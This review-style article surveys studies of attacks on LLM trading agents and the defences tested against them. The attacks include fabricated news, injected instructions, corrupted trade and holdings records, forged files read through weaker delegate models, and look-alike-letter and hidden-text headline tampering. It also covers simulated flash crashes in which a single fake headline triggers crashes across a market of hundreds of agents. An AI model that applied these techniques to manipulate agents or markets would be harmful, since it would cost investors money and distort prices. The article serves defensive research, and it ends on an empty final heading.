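In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua and colleagues studied how the damage grows as hostile posts make up a larger share of what a trading team reads. The team had three analysts, who covered social media, company accounts and news. A coordinator combined their views, a risk controller checked the result, and a separate component placed the order. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. One simulated attacker wrote only pessimistic posts about Apple, and another chose each post's sentiment at random.

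As the pessimistic share of posts rose from 15% to 75%, the shift in the social media analyst's forecasts grew from −0.78 to −1.41. The coordinator's shift grew much less, from −0.41 to −0.59, because it also received input from two analysts that hadn't read the posts. The attack reduced the team's return by 0.6 percentage points at a 15% share, 3.2 at 30% and 4.4 at 75%, so most of the increase came between 15% and 30%.

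The researchers then gave the same pessimistic posts to other designs. The table shows the change in each one's return over the month, in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Design | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.4 |
| One coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
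| Bull and bear coordinators | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Three paired coordinators | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| TradingAgents | −2.1 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.7 |

The single agent, which read all three kinds of source itself, did badly even at the lowest dose. The study includes two designs meant as defences. In one, a bull coordinator looks only for reasons to buy, a bear coordinator looks only for reasons to sell, and a third agent reconciles them. In the other, three coordinators each concentrate on a different pair of sources, and a fourth agent is told to combine their views, favouring those that agree and giving outliers less weight.

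Sua and colleagues conclude that the paired design works because it gives less weight to extreme views, but most of the protection seems to have come from averaging in one coordinator whose forecasts barely moved. At 15%, the three coordinators' forecasts shifted by −0.37, −0.52 and −0.03, an average of −0.31, and the combined forecast shifted by the same amount. The combined forecast is also very close to the plain average at 30% and 45%, and does somewhat better only at higher doses. The coordinator that barely moved was presumably the one that paired company accounts with news and so ignored social media.

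If that is right, the instruction to favour agreement could even be a weakness. When the attacker corrupts one of three sources, two of the three pairs contain it, so the honest coordinator is the outlier.

### Were the defences free?

The security tax of the two defensive designs is unknown because there are no clean returns for them, but there is some reason to think they have one. In a recorded decision from 5 November 2021, the bull coordinator was strongly positive, the bear coordinator was negative, and the combined view was close to neutral, which amounted to holding. A team that tends towards neutral whenever its coordinators disagree will lose little to hostile posts, but it may also fail to act on real news, since an important announcement usually gives both sides something to argue about.

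The extra agents also make the system slower and more expensive to run. The paired design requires four coordinator decisions where the ordinary design requires one, but Sua and colleagues didn't report the added delay or computing cost.

The evidence covers only one stock, Apple, for one month, November 2021. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its training data probably included that period. Comparing attacked runs with clean ones removes part of the resulting bias, but if the model has partly memorized Apple's prices, pessimistic posts might affect its trades less than they would in a period after its training data ends.

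The result also depends on the direction of the market. Apple's shares rose by about 10% that month, so posts that made the team pessimistic were bound to be expensive. In a falling month, the same posts might have saved it money. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ in a long decline, when a hostile story may happen to match the facts.

The random attacker's results give a rough idea of the noise. Its posts were meaningless, but they raised the one-coordinator team's returns by between 0.9 and 2.3 points because they happened to make the team slightly more optimistic about a stock that was going up. If such posts can change the monthly return by two points, the gap between the two defensive designs, which is never more than about one point, is very weak evidence that either design is better.

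The difference between the single agent and the better teams is larger, at around four to six points, and it appeared again with a small Qwen model. With that model, the single agent lost between 4.5 and 5.2 points at every dose, while both defensive designs lost less than one point. This is reasonable evidence that splitting up the sources protected the team in the month tested.

### Attacks on prompts, memory and account records

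Besides news and social media, a trading agent relies on its instructions, its record of past trades and its current holdings. Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) attacked these components one at a time in *TradeTrap*. Their agents traded about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks in October 2025, starting with $5,000 and paying no fees.

They tested two kinds of trader. The adaptive agent decided for itself which tools to use and when. The procedural agent followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. The table shows their returns for the month before and after each attack:

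| Attack | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated news | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% under attack |
| Altered instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| False trade history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| False current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

Yan and colleagues think the procedural agent's fixed structure partly protected it from fake news. Its returns don't establish this, because the results don't include a run of the same agent on genuine news. In the other tests it returned under 1% when it wasn't attacked, so its 5.83% return under attack is hard to interpret. The agent did keep its positions small and varied, which is better evidence that its structure limited the damage.

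The adaptive agent earned 11.59% with genuine news and 7.81% with no news, so disconnecting the news feed would carry a security tax of 3.8 points in a month with no attack. Fake news lowered the return by 6.3 points, so disconnecting the feed would raise average returns only if fake news was present in more than about 60% of months.

Whether cutting off the news hurt the agent depends on the measure of performance. Genuine news led the agent to take much larger bets, with as much as 80% of its money in one stock. Its Sharpe ratio was 4.34 with news and 5.72 without. An owner who cared about return relative to risk might conclude that cutting off the news did no harm, at least in this one month.

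Altering the adaptive agent's instructions increased its number of trades from 47 to 391. The return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%, which probably understates the damage because the backtest charged no fees.

The most extreme result came from corrupting the agents' records of what they owned. The adaptive agent's records always showed that it held none of a particular stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent's return went up. The procedural agent's records always showed that it still had shares to sell, so it kept selling and built up a huge short position, which is a bet that the price will fall. The price rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money.

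At that point, the procedural agent's average exposure was more than six times the value of its account, compared with about a fifth in the clean run. A hard limit of one times the account's value would have prevented most of the loss and probably wouldn't have affected normal trading. It looks like a useful defence with almost no security tax, though Yan and colleagues didn't test it. The limit would have to use the broker's own records, because a check that relied on the agent's false figures would have approved every sale.

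### Are teams safer than single agents?

Both studies that compared trading teams with a single agent usually found the teams safer. In Na and colleagues' tests of forced purchases, attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and between 29.1% and 48.1% of the time against the four teams. The gap was smaller with Qwen3, where attacks succeeded 87.9% of the time against the single agent and between 60.1% and 82.2% of the time against the teams. In Sua and colleagues' GPT-4o mini runs, the single agent lost more money than any team at every share of hostile posts. With the Qwen model, the single agent still lost more than either defensive design, but the team with one coordinator lost as much as the single agent when 45% of the posts were hostile, and more than it at higher shares.

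Yet when Hagag and colleagues asked browsing and coding agents to do something harmful, most team designs completed more of the harmful tasks than a single agent did. The two sets of results measure different things:

| | Trading backtests | Misuse tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider, or someone controlling one agent | The user who sets the task |
| Entry point | One source or one member | The request given to the whole system |
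| Measure | Changed trades or lost returns | Harmful tasks completed |

In both settings, dividing the work means that each agent sees only part of the information. The other analysts can therefore contradict a false report about Apple that reached only one of them, but no agent objects to a harmful request that has been split into innocent-looking pieces. For a trading firm, splitting the analysis among several agents might protect it from planted news while making it easier for a customer to use the same agents to manipulate a price.

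It is less clear that teamwork itself explains the trading results. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some members of a three-agent team and had the team debate a question. They compared the debate with an exposure-matched baseline, in which three independent copies of the same model voted without debating and the same number of copies read the false passage.

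When one agent in three had read the passage, debating was never significantly better than voting without discussion. On questions of moral judgement, debating was worse for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate also ended in a vote. The two honest agents would have outvoted the misinformed one, but discussion gave it a chance to persuade them. Debate helped only when most agents were misinformed, and then by up to 24 points with a final vote. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with fewer than 5,000 for the independent copies.

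Neither trading study used such a baseline. In Na and colleagues' comparison, for example, altering a single agent's objective corrupts the only decision-maker, while altering the market analyst's objective corrupts one of three agents. Much of the team's advantage may come from the attacker controlling a smaller share of it. The owner still benefits, but three separate agents and a vote might provide the same benefit with less computation than a long debate. Wang and Saxena found that peer debate did little to stop fabricated news, while a hierarchical team stopped most of it.

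Becker and colleagues also found a simpler defence, which was to add one sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage and then voted, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. It made no detectable difference when the passage was true or there was none. This worked much better than the general warnings in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, which made agents refuse harmless requests. Becker and colleagues' warning concerned a particular piece of evidence, and the task was to answer a question, so there was no unusual request to refuse. A trading team might be a harder case, because it has to decide how much to bet on evidence that nobody has confirmed.

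A team can also be less safe than a single agent against planted information. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) hid forged records among genuine files and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questions about them. When the strong main model read the files itself, it accepted the false answer once in 180 questions for each of two kinds of forgery. When it had to delegate the reading to a weaker, cheaper model, it accepted the false answer 20 times for one kind and 75 times for the other. It made no such errors when a second copy of the strong model did the reading.

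The weaker model's omissions were part of the problem. When the main model read the files directly, it always detected that the more damaging forgery lacked signs of a genuine record. The weaker model's summary mentioned this only 96 times out of 180. Even when it did, the main model sometimes accepted the forgery, so better summaries wouldn't have solved the problem completely.

Trading teams often divide the work this way because analysts read a lot of text, and using cheap models for it lowers the cost. In Na and colleagues' GPT-4.1 teams, the analysts ran on the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But their decision agent also received reports from analysts that had read other sources, while Wang and Mannby's main model had only the weak reader's account. A team is therefore more likely to be safer than a single agent if its members contribute separate evidence. If the decision depends entirely on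 one cheap model's summary of the news, the owner may do better to pay for a stronger reader or let the decision agent read the original.

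## Decision tests with fabricated news

A backtest measures an attack partly by what prices did afterwards, so a forced purchase looks harmless if the share rises. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena mostly avoided this problem by testing one decision at a time and counting any change in the trading order as a successful attack. They ran about 10,000 tests on 15 US stocks. Most used GPT-4o mini, a small model, in an agent that follows price trends and makes one model call per decision.

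### False facts and false instructions

Fabricated information changed 62% of decisions, while instruction-style prompt injection changed 14%. Even the weakest kind of fabrication, a vague claim that the mood around a stock had shifted, changed 51% of decisions, compared with 23% for the strongest kind of injection.

The agent's job explains most of the difference. The agent usually ignores instructions to drop its trading policy because they conflict with its prompt, but a false report creates no such conflict, since the agent is meant to act on news.

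The gap may be smaller in other systems. A quarter of the injections were meant to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have, and excluding those injections raises the success rate to 16%. In Na and colleagues' trading team, hidden instructions in social media posts worked slightly better than fabricated news.

The 62% is also an average over very different cases, all from a single trading day. Success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. It averaged 68% for the ten stocks the agent had planned to leave alone and 48% for the five it had planned to buy. When the attack was a fake panel of technical indicators, the rates were 91% and 12%, because the real indicators already supported the purchases. A firm that tests a defence on a day when its agent is mostly buying could get a very different result a week later.

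Even without any added defence, the agent checked which company a report was about, though not whether it was true. A false report naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions. Surrounding the false report with other news didn't help. On three stocks, a single false report among 240 other headlines still changed the decision every time. Those headlines were general market commentary, however, and a genuine report contradicting the false one might have worked better.

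### The wording test

Wang and Saxena also varied the wording of a false claim while keeping its content the same. A report of a chief executive's arrest changed the decision every time, but never did when they removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing. Words of doubt cut success by 60–80%, and the report's length made little difference.

The test was small, with one stock per report and five runs per wording. Still, the fall from every run to none, which happened with the arrest report, is hard to attribute to chance. It means the agent was responding more to signs of credibility than to the claim.

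Genuine urgent news has the same signs as fabricated news, so an agent that filtered out items with those signs would also ignore real events. Nobody has measured what such an agent would earn.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) planted fabricated articles among the news that small language models read before estimating the probability of an event. Labelling the articles as coming from a major wire service, an obscure website or a common outlet made almost no difference. This does not necessarily conflict with the other test's result, because that test removed the source from the text instead of swapping one publisher's label for another. Both results would make sense if the models respond to whether a report has a source but much less to which source it is.

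### Several analysts, a chain or a debate

Changing who reports to whom reduced attack success more than any other defence. Wang and Saxena gave the same false news items to three kinds of team, using eight stocks and 200 attacked runs for each. The model-call counts in the table assume one call per agent at each step.

| Arrangement | Attack success | Model calls per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1 |
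| Chain: news analyst, risk evaluator, trader | 28.5% | 3 |
| Three analysts, an aggregator, a trader | 9% | 5 |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74.5% | At least 7 |

The debate cost the most to run and gave no protection. Over two rounds, the analysts reached an apparent consensus on the false story, and the trader acted on it. Becker and colleagues found something similar when one agent in three was misinformed and had the chance to persuade the others.

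In the two hierarchical teams, the false story also reached at least one agent's report in every run. The trader then received a hedged summary and usually declined to act. Wang and Saxena credit the cross-checking between analysts, but the chain had only one news analyst and still stopped most attacks. Another possible explanation is that summarising a report removes the source and urgency that made it persuasive. Showing the trader the original wording next to the summary would test this.

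The 9% may not apply to other hierarchical teams. Na and colleagues' centralised team also had one decision-maker. When its news analyst read fabricated articles, the team made the purchase the attacker wanted on 23.6% of the available days.

The loss of efficiency is mostly unmeasured. The team with an aggregator needs five times as many model calls as a single agent. If the analysts work in parallel, a decision takes three steps, as in the chain, but the study doesn't report the delay in seconds. This team's false-positive rate of about zero comes from only eight decisions, one of them a trade, which is too few to detect a small drop in trading.

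A more important cost could be that the team fails to react to true news. It can't tell that a report of an arrest is false, so it would respond the same way to a true report with the same wording and market data. Given false hard facts of this kind, the single agent changed its decision in all 40 runs, and the team with an aggregator did so in about five. Had the reports been true, the team would have failed to react in the other 35 or so, at least until prices moved or more outlets covered the story. Replaying genuine shocks from the past could reveal this cost, which eight decisions on ordinary headlines can't.

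### Larger models

Wang and Saxena ran five strong attacks on five stocks, and the overall success rate fell from 65% with GPT-4o mini to 44% with the larger GPT-4o. Fake indicators and fake agreement between several sources stopped working completely on GPT-4o because they contradicted figures the agent already had, but false facts still worked 93% of the time.

GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better overall, at 45%. It ignored the false facts about the two stocks it had planned to leave alone, but not those about the other three. Fake indicators changed 60% of its decisions.

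These rates may be too low, because the tests presented the false item in a block marked as adversarial. A separate test of four cheaper models compared this format with an ordinary headline at the top of the news. With the headline, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 34% to 60% against GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed against the other two models.

Larger models cost 10 to 100 times as much per call as small ones, and reasoning adds seconds or minutes to each decision. Wang and Saxena say a retail trader would choose a small model for these reasons, but they didn't compare the models' returns on clean news. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be more sceptical of a report that nothing else supports.

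### Conservative trading

The agent had three settings for how readily it traded. Attacks changed 70% of decisions in the aggressive setting, 55% in the medium one and 28% in the conservative one.

The 28% average in the conservative setting comes entirely from two stocks. Attacks worked 70% of the time on Tesla and Amazon, which the agent had planned to buy, and never on the three stocks it had planned to leave alone. For Tesla, the success rate was higher than in the aggressive setting, where it was 50%. The average therefore depends on which stocks were tested, and with a different five it could have been anywhere between 0% and 70%.

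A rate of zero also means that none of the ten reports tested led to a trade in those three stocks. The agent would presumably have ignored the same reports if they had been true. Wang and Saxena didn't measure how many trades the agent misses under the conservative setting or what those trades would have earned.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence on how caution affects returns when nobody is attacking. It replayed three periods of the US market: a rise in 2026, a long fall in 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules to the prompt, including one to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, raised returns by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The margin of error, from −0.7 to +14.5, just includes zero.

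So caution did not visibly reduce performance there, but the gain came mainly from how much stock the agents held and when. In 2022, the rules more than halved the share of the account in stocks. If the sample had included only rising markets, caution would probably have reduced performance.

### One day of altered headlines

Changes in an agent's decisions are again a poor guide to how much money an attack loses. Wang and Saxena ran their agent for two months on six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's own money, and fed it false good news every day. The owner was better off by an average of $1,309, though one stock accounted for most of that gain. The attack still did harm, because it deepened the account's largest fall from a peak by 7.9 percentage points. False bad news cost the owner an average of $309.

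A much smaller attack caused larger losses in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026). Their system combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of headlines and traded ten large US stocks for 14 months from February 2024. They altered the headlines about one stock on one day, reran the whole period, and repeated this for each stock on every day it had news. One version of the attack replaced letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, so the system didn't recognise the name. The other added text invisible to human readers that made the headline seem negative to the system.

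The system gained 19.2% without an attack. A one-day attack using unrecognised names lowered this by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and one using hidden text lowered it by 3.2. The worst attack, on Tesla on 28 February 2024, lowered it by 17.7 points, almost the entire profit. This is the loss over the full 14 months, although the paper describes it as a fall in annual returns. Altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February raised the return by 4.6 points.

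These effects are surprisingly large for one day. In Na and colleagues' backtest, an attack on one day's decision cost less than 0.1% of the account on average. One reason for the difference is that Na and colleagues kept later decisions fixed, while Rizvani and colleagues let them change. A missed purchase leaves cash for other stocks, which alters later trades. A system this sensitive might also react strongly to a harmless change in one day's news, so the attack's design may not account for all of the 3.7 points.

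Rizvani and colleagues also built a defence that converts the look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before the model reads them. It takes less than a tenth of a second per headline and stopped that attack every time, but it doesn't cover every look-alike symbol. A broader version would catch more attacks but would also alter some genuine headlines, and they found an example in their data.

Their other suggestion is to use a model that is harder to fool. Of the ten they tried, OpenAI's o3 was by far the most robust, and look-alike letters changed its return by an average of only 0.5 points. But it earned 16.8% on clean news, while the best earner, the finance-trained FinLLaMA, earned 19.5% and moved by 3.9 points under attack. Let q be the probability of one such attack during the 14 months. The two models have the same expected return when:

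19.5 − 3.9q = 16.8 − 0.5q

This gives q = 2.7 ÷ 3.4, or about 79%. The real figure is probably higher, because 3.9 and 0.5 are average sizes of change, including cases where the attack raised returns.

Robustness probably did not cause the lower return. Among the seven general-purpose models, o3 was the most robust and also earned the most on clean news. The trade-off appears only in the comparison with models trained for finance. The gap of 2.7 points may also be due to chance, since two runs of the same model in Wang's backtests differed by 5.2 points on average. For look-alike letters, an owner could avoid choosing between robustness and return by running the letter-cleaning step before FinLLaMA.

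### Small edits to Bitcoin news

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to real articles about Bitcoin, such as a different figure or cause, and used the trading agent's reactions to improve later fakes. The full attack, which also altered the agent's own prompt, changed 16 of its 60 decisions (26.7%) over 60 days in March and April 2023. An outsider couldn't normally alter the prompt, and without that part the attack changed 14 decisions.

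The fakes made up 69% of the items the agent retrieved, and about three-quarters of its decisions stayed the same. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached a decision, but the formula divides by everything the agent retrieved.

The defence gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past, so that it could compare the news with the market. Attack success fell to 18.3%, or 11 of 60 decisions, but a difference of five decisions could easily be chance. The share of fake news in what the agent read also fell, to 42%, so the agent may have seen less false news rather than resisted it better.

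Liu and colleagues' main results don't include a run with this defence and no attack, so its security tax is unknown. The agent returned 23.5% with clean news, 22.3% under attack and 32.3% under attack with the defence. The ten-point gain can't be credited to the defence, because three other attacks in the same test raised the return to between 40% and 53%. Bitcoin was rising, and changing a decision often raised the return by luck.

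### What it costs to block genuine news

Few studies report how often a defence blocks genuine news. Lu and Zhang do, although their agents forecast events rather than trading. They used 500 questions that had already been settled and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. They measure clean performance with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

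They tested three defences. One accepted only the 2,000 most common publishers. Another made a separate forecast from each article and took the median. The last was a filter that removed text a language model found too predictable, since machine-written articles tend to be. The table shows how often fabricated articles pushed a forecast from one side of 50% to the other:

| Defence | Clean Brier score | Simple attack | Adapted attack |
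|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 74% | – |
| Approved publishers | 0.248 | 14% | 77% |
| Separate forecasts | 0.222 | 18% | 52% |
| Predictability filter | Not reported | All fakes removed | 67% |

The simple attack used five articles, except against separate forecasts, where it used one. All three defences stopped it almost completely, given that about 12–13% of forecasts crossed the line by chance alone. None stopped an attacker who adapted by faking the publisher's name, publishing five articles instead of one, or making the text less predictable.

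Separate forecasts had a negative security tax, meaning that the defence improved clean performance, because the undefended forecaster was poor. It scored 0.250, the same as answering 50% to every question, and became too confident that an event would happen as it read more articles. Making separate forecasts removed that bias. A better forecaster might not benefit from this defence. Telling the model to rely more on base rates and keep only the most relevant articles improved the clean score to 0.184 but made the forecaster slightly easier to attack. The stricter selection removed more genuine articles than fake ones.

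Lu and Zhang set the predictability filter to block 5% of genuine articles, but they don't report how much accuracy this loses. The loss would depend on which articles are blocked. The filter removes the most predictable text, which might include the formulaic company announcements that traders rely on. Wang and Saxena's evaluation software includes an example filter for trading news, but they haven't published results for it.

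The cost of a false positive depends on what the blocked news was worth. Rizvani and colleagues' attack with look-alike letters incidentally provides an estimate, because it causes genuine headlines to be dropped, as an overcautious filter would. By that estimate, wrongly blocking one stock's news for one day would cost their system about 3.7 points, while removing the news altogether cost 11.3. One stock's headlines on one day are unlikely to be worth a third of all the news about ten stocks over 14 months, so the 3.7 points probably reflect the system's instability more than the true cost of a false positive.

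Wang's benchmark produced a very different result. Two models traded in all three periods with and without headlines, in 18 matched pairs of runs. Removing every headline changed returns by −0.3 points on average, with a margin of error from −3.4 to +2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong company did no measurable harm either. The agents cited the news for 29% of their decisions but gained nothing measurable from it. The only visible harm from removing it was that the worst weekly loss was slightly larger, by 0.8 points.

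This is better evidence than a single run, though it covers only large US stocks and agents that decide once a week. The owner of such an agent might lose almost nothing by blocking a lot of genuine news or by disconnecting the news feed. Disconnecting the feed cost 3.8 points in Yan and colleagues' test, but that test covered only one month.

Faster traders have more to lose from delay. Wang found that in 2026 the prices of ten large stocks moved by an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings news and company forecasts within about an hour of the headline. The average movement after that could not be distinguished from zero. A check that takes an hour could therefore cost a fast agent up to about 0.4% per trade on such news. The true cost would be lower, because the 0.40% is measured from the last price before the headline, and no one reacting to the headline could have traded at that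 price.

A firm could estimate the security cost for its own agent by recording which news items each decision used and where they came from, then checking which of those items a filter would have blocked. Of the systems that *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reviews, only NextFund logs the path from evidence to trade.

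## Simulated markets with many agents

In a backtest, an agent's orders never change the price, so the test misses any harm that spreads through prices from one owner's agent to another's. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured that harm in a simulated market, which is part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating trading designs. They recorded how three language models trade, then filled a market with up to 800 agents that trade as those models did.

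### How the simulation works

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each saw 108 market snapshots three times and answered each time with an order to buy, sell or hold. In every snapshot the agent owned 300 shares. The snapshots varied the stock (Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil), the price change over the last five minutes (nine values from −6% to +6%), and whether the position was new or already down 3%. Half also included a fake, unsourced headline reporting that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

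DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of the whole position. Without the headline, Luna never traded, and DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money. In that condition, Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

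Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline instead reported a lowered profit forecast or a chief executive's resignation. A prompt that imitated a trading team, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager urging caution, made little difference.

The simulated market trades one share for one hour, in steps of one second. The share is always worth $100, and its price moves according to a simple rule:

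price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact, λ, starts at $0.0004 per share, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. It can rise fivefold when prices have been volatile, because buyers tend to withdraw in a panic. Value traders pull the price back toward $100 by buying 80 shares per second for every dollar it is below that level and selling at the same rate when it is above.

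Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at times staggered across agents. That interval comes from timing five complete runs of TradingAgents in its fastest configuration, so a typical installation would probably be slower. Each agent buys or sells with the same probability as its model did in the nearest snapshots.

Wang and Saxena tested three shocks, each starting ten minutes into the hour:

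- **A fake headline** reaches 14 out of 15 agents, matching the share of published designs that read news. With no agents in the market, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- **A large sale** of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6% on its own.
- **An outside crash**, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, lowers it by 9.2%. This resembles the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

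They count any fall of at least 5% below the share's value as a flash crash, and ran most settings 50 times.

In this market, the speed of selling matters more than the total sold. If someone sells S shares per second, the price falls until the value traders are buying S shares per second, which happens when the price is S ÷ 80 dollars too low. The large sale runs at 200 shares per second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The outside crash runs at 733 shares per second, which gives a fall of $9.17. Both figures are very close to the simulated results.

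### One headline and 400 agents

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the headline appears at minute ten and nothing happens for four minutes, presumably because each agent takes 240 seconds to turn the news into an order. Then the roughly 373 agents that have seen the headline each sell 300 shares, about 112,000 in total over four minutes. The price falls to about $91, but the value traders buy the cheap shares and the price is back near $100 within minutes.

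In runs like this one, the agents sell 63% of their shares at least 5% below value, and their owners lose 5.2% of their holdings and don't get that money back. An attacker who had bet against the stock beforehand would profit without compromising any of the agents.

The agents sell slightly fewer shares than the large sale, but in less than half the time. If their orders arrived evenly, the formula above would predict a fall of 5.8%. The average simulated fall is 9.6%, probably because each agent's 300 shares arrive in a single second and the resulting volatility raises λ.

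The headline causes a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The rates for the other two models are within eight percentage points of these.

Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest is a fake press release about the company Emulex, which wiped $2.2 billion off its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. The table shows how often each model sold:

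| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hacked Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Report of a Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

Luna agents nearly always held after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, usually with the explanation that the news needed confirmation. This caution did no visible harm in the test, but the test didn't include true reports of the same kind. The agents weren't as cautious after the press release, when 200 agents of any of the three models crashed the market in 92% of runs.

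The 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, but the researchers replaced his name with "the President". With the original wording, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have recognized the event, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax.

### Crashes without an attacker

DeepSeek agents can also turn an ordinary fall into a crash just because they tend to sell when they are losing money. The large sale lowers the price by only 2.6% without them, but becomes a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 of them. The outside crash deepens from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. With 400 agents, their owners end up 6.9% worse off than if they had held their shares.

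Luna agents don't react to prices alone, so they don't deepen either fall. Gemini agents have an intermediate effect, because some of them buy as the price drops. It takes 800 Gemini agents to deepen the outside crash to 11.6%.

A model can therefore start a crash after a fake headline even if it ignores prices. If it sells when prices fall, it can also worsen a crash that started elsewhere. A single sentence in the prompt can change how a model responds to prices. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, the momentum traders among the Luna agents began selling when prices fell. The outside crash then deepened to 12.7% with 400 Luna agents, and the large sale became a flash crash in every run.

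The results for price shocks are less certain than those for the headline because they depend on only nine model answers per market state. When the researchers resampled those answers, the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases, but the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the large sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Comparing the defences

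The researchers tested three defences that act outside the language model and a fourth that US exchanges already use:

- **Corroboration** lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.
- **The order freeze** blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The trigger is three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market.
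- **Hard limits** cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **The exchange pause** keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

This table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Defence | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
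|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three outside the model | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration stops the headline crash completely but does nothing when agents react to prices. It works only if the second source is independent. When corroboration failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

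An agent can easily mistake a copied report for confirmation. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* describes a live experiment in which 200 agents traded pretend money at real prices for seven days in October 2026. One agent reported an attack in Kuwait to its group as new, and two minutes and 20 seconds later a second agent published the same story as its own. Another agent then discovered that the attack had happened in March. The copy would have satisfied any rule that required only a second report.

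Hard limits work well against falling prices because they stop losing agents from selling. They work less well against the headline because most agents sell before they have lost anything. With hard limits in place, 6% of the headline runs still crashed. The order freeze is the best single defence in the table. The first sharp fall triggers it, and it blocks orders that haven't reached the market.

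The exchange never paused trading in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, slow enough for the five-minute average to fall along with the price. During the outside crash, the exchange paused trading twice per run, but the agents still deepened the fall by 3.7 percentage points.

Limiting losses by selling is much more dangerous. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which automatically sells an agent's shares once the agent has lost 3%. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price collapsed by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered more stop-losses. If 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares at the same moment, the price would drop by $48 even at the lowest value of λ.

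The order freeze didn't prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the freeze on, all 150 runs of the outside crash still collapsed. A hard limit at the same 3% threshold avoids the problem because it halts the agent without selling its shares. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists simultaneous stop-losses as a risk when many agents use similar strategies.

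### What the defences cost

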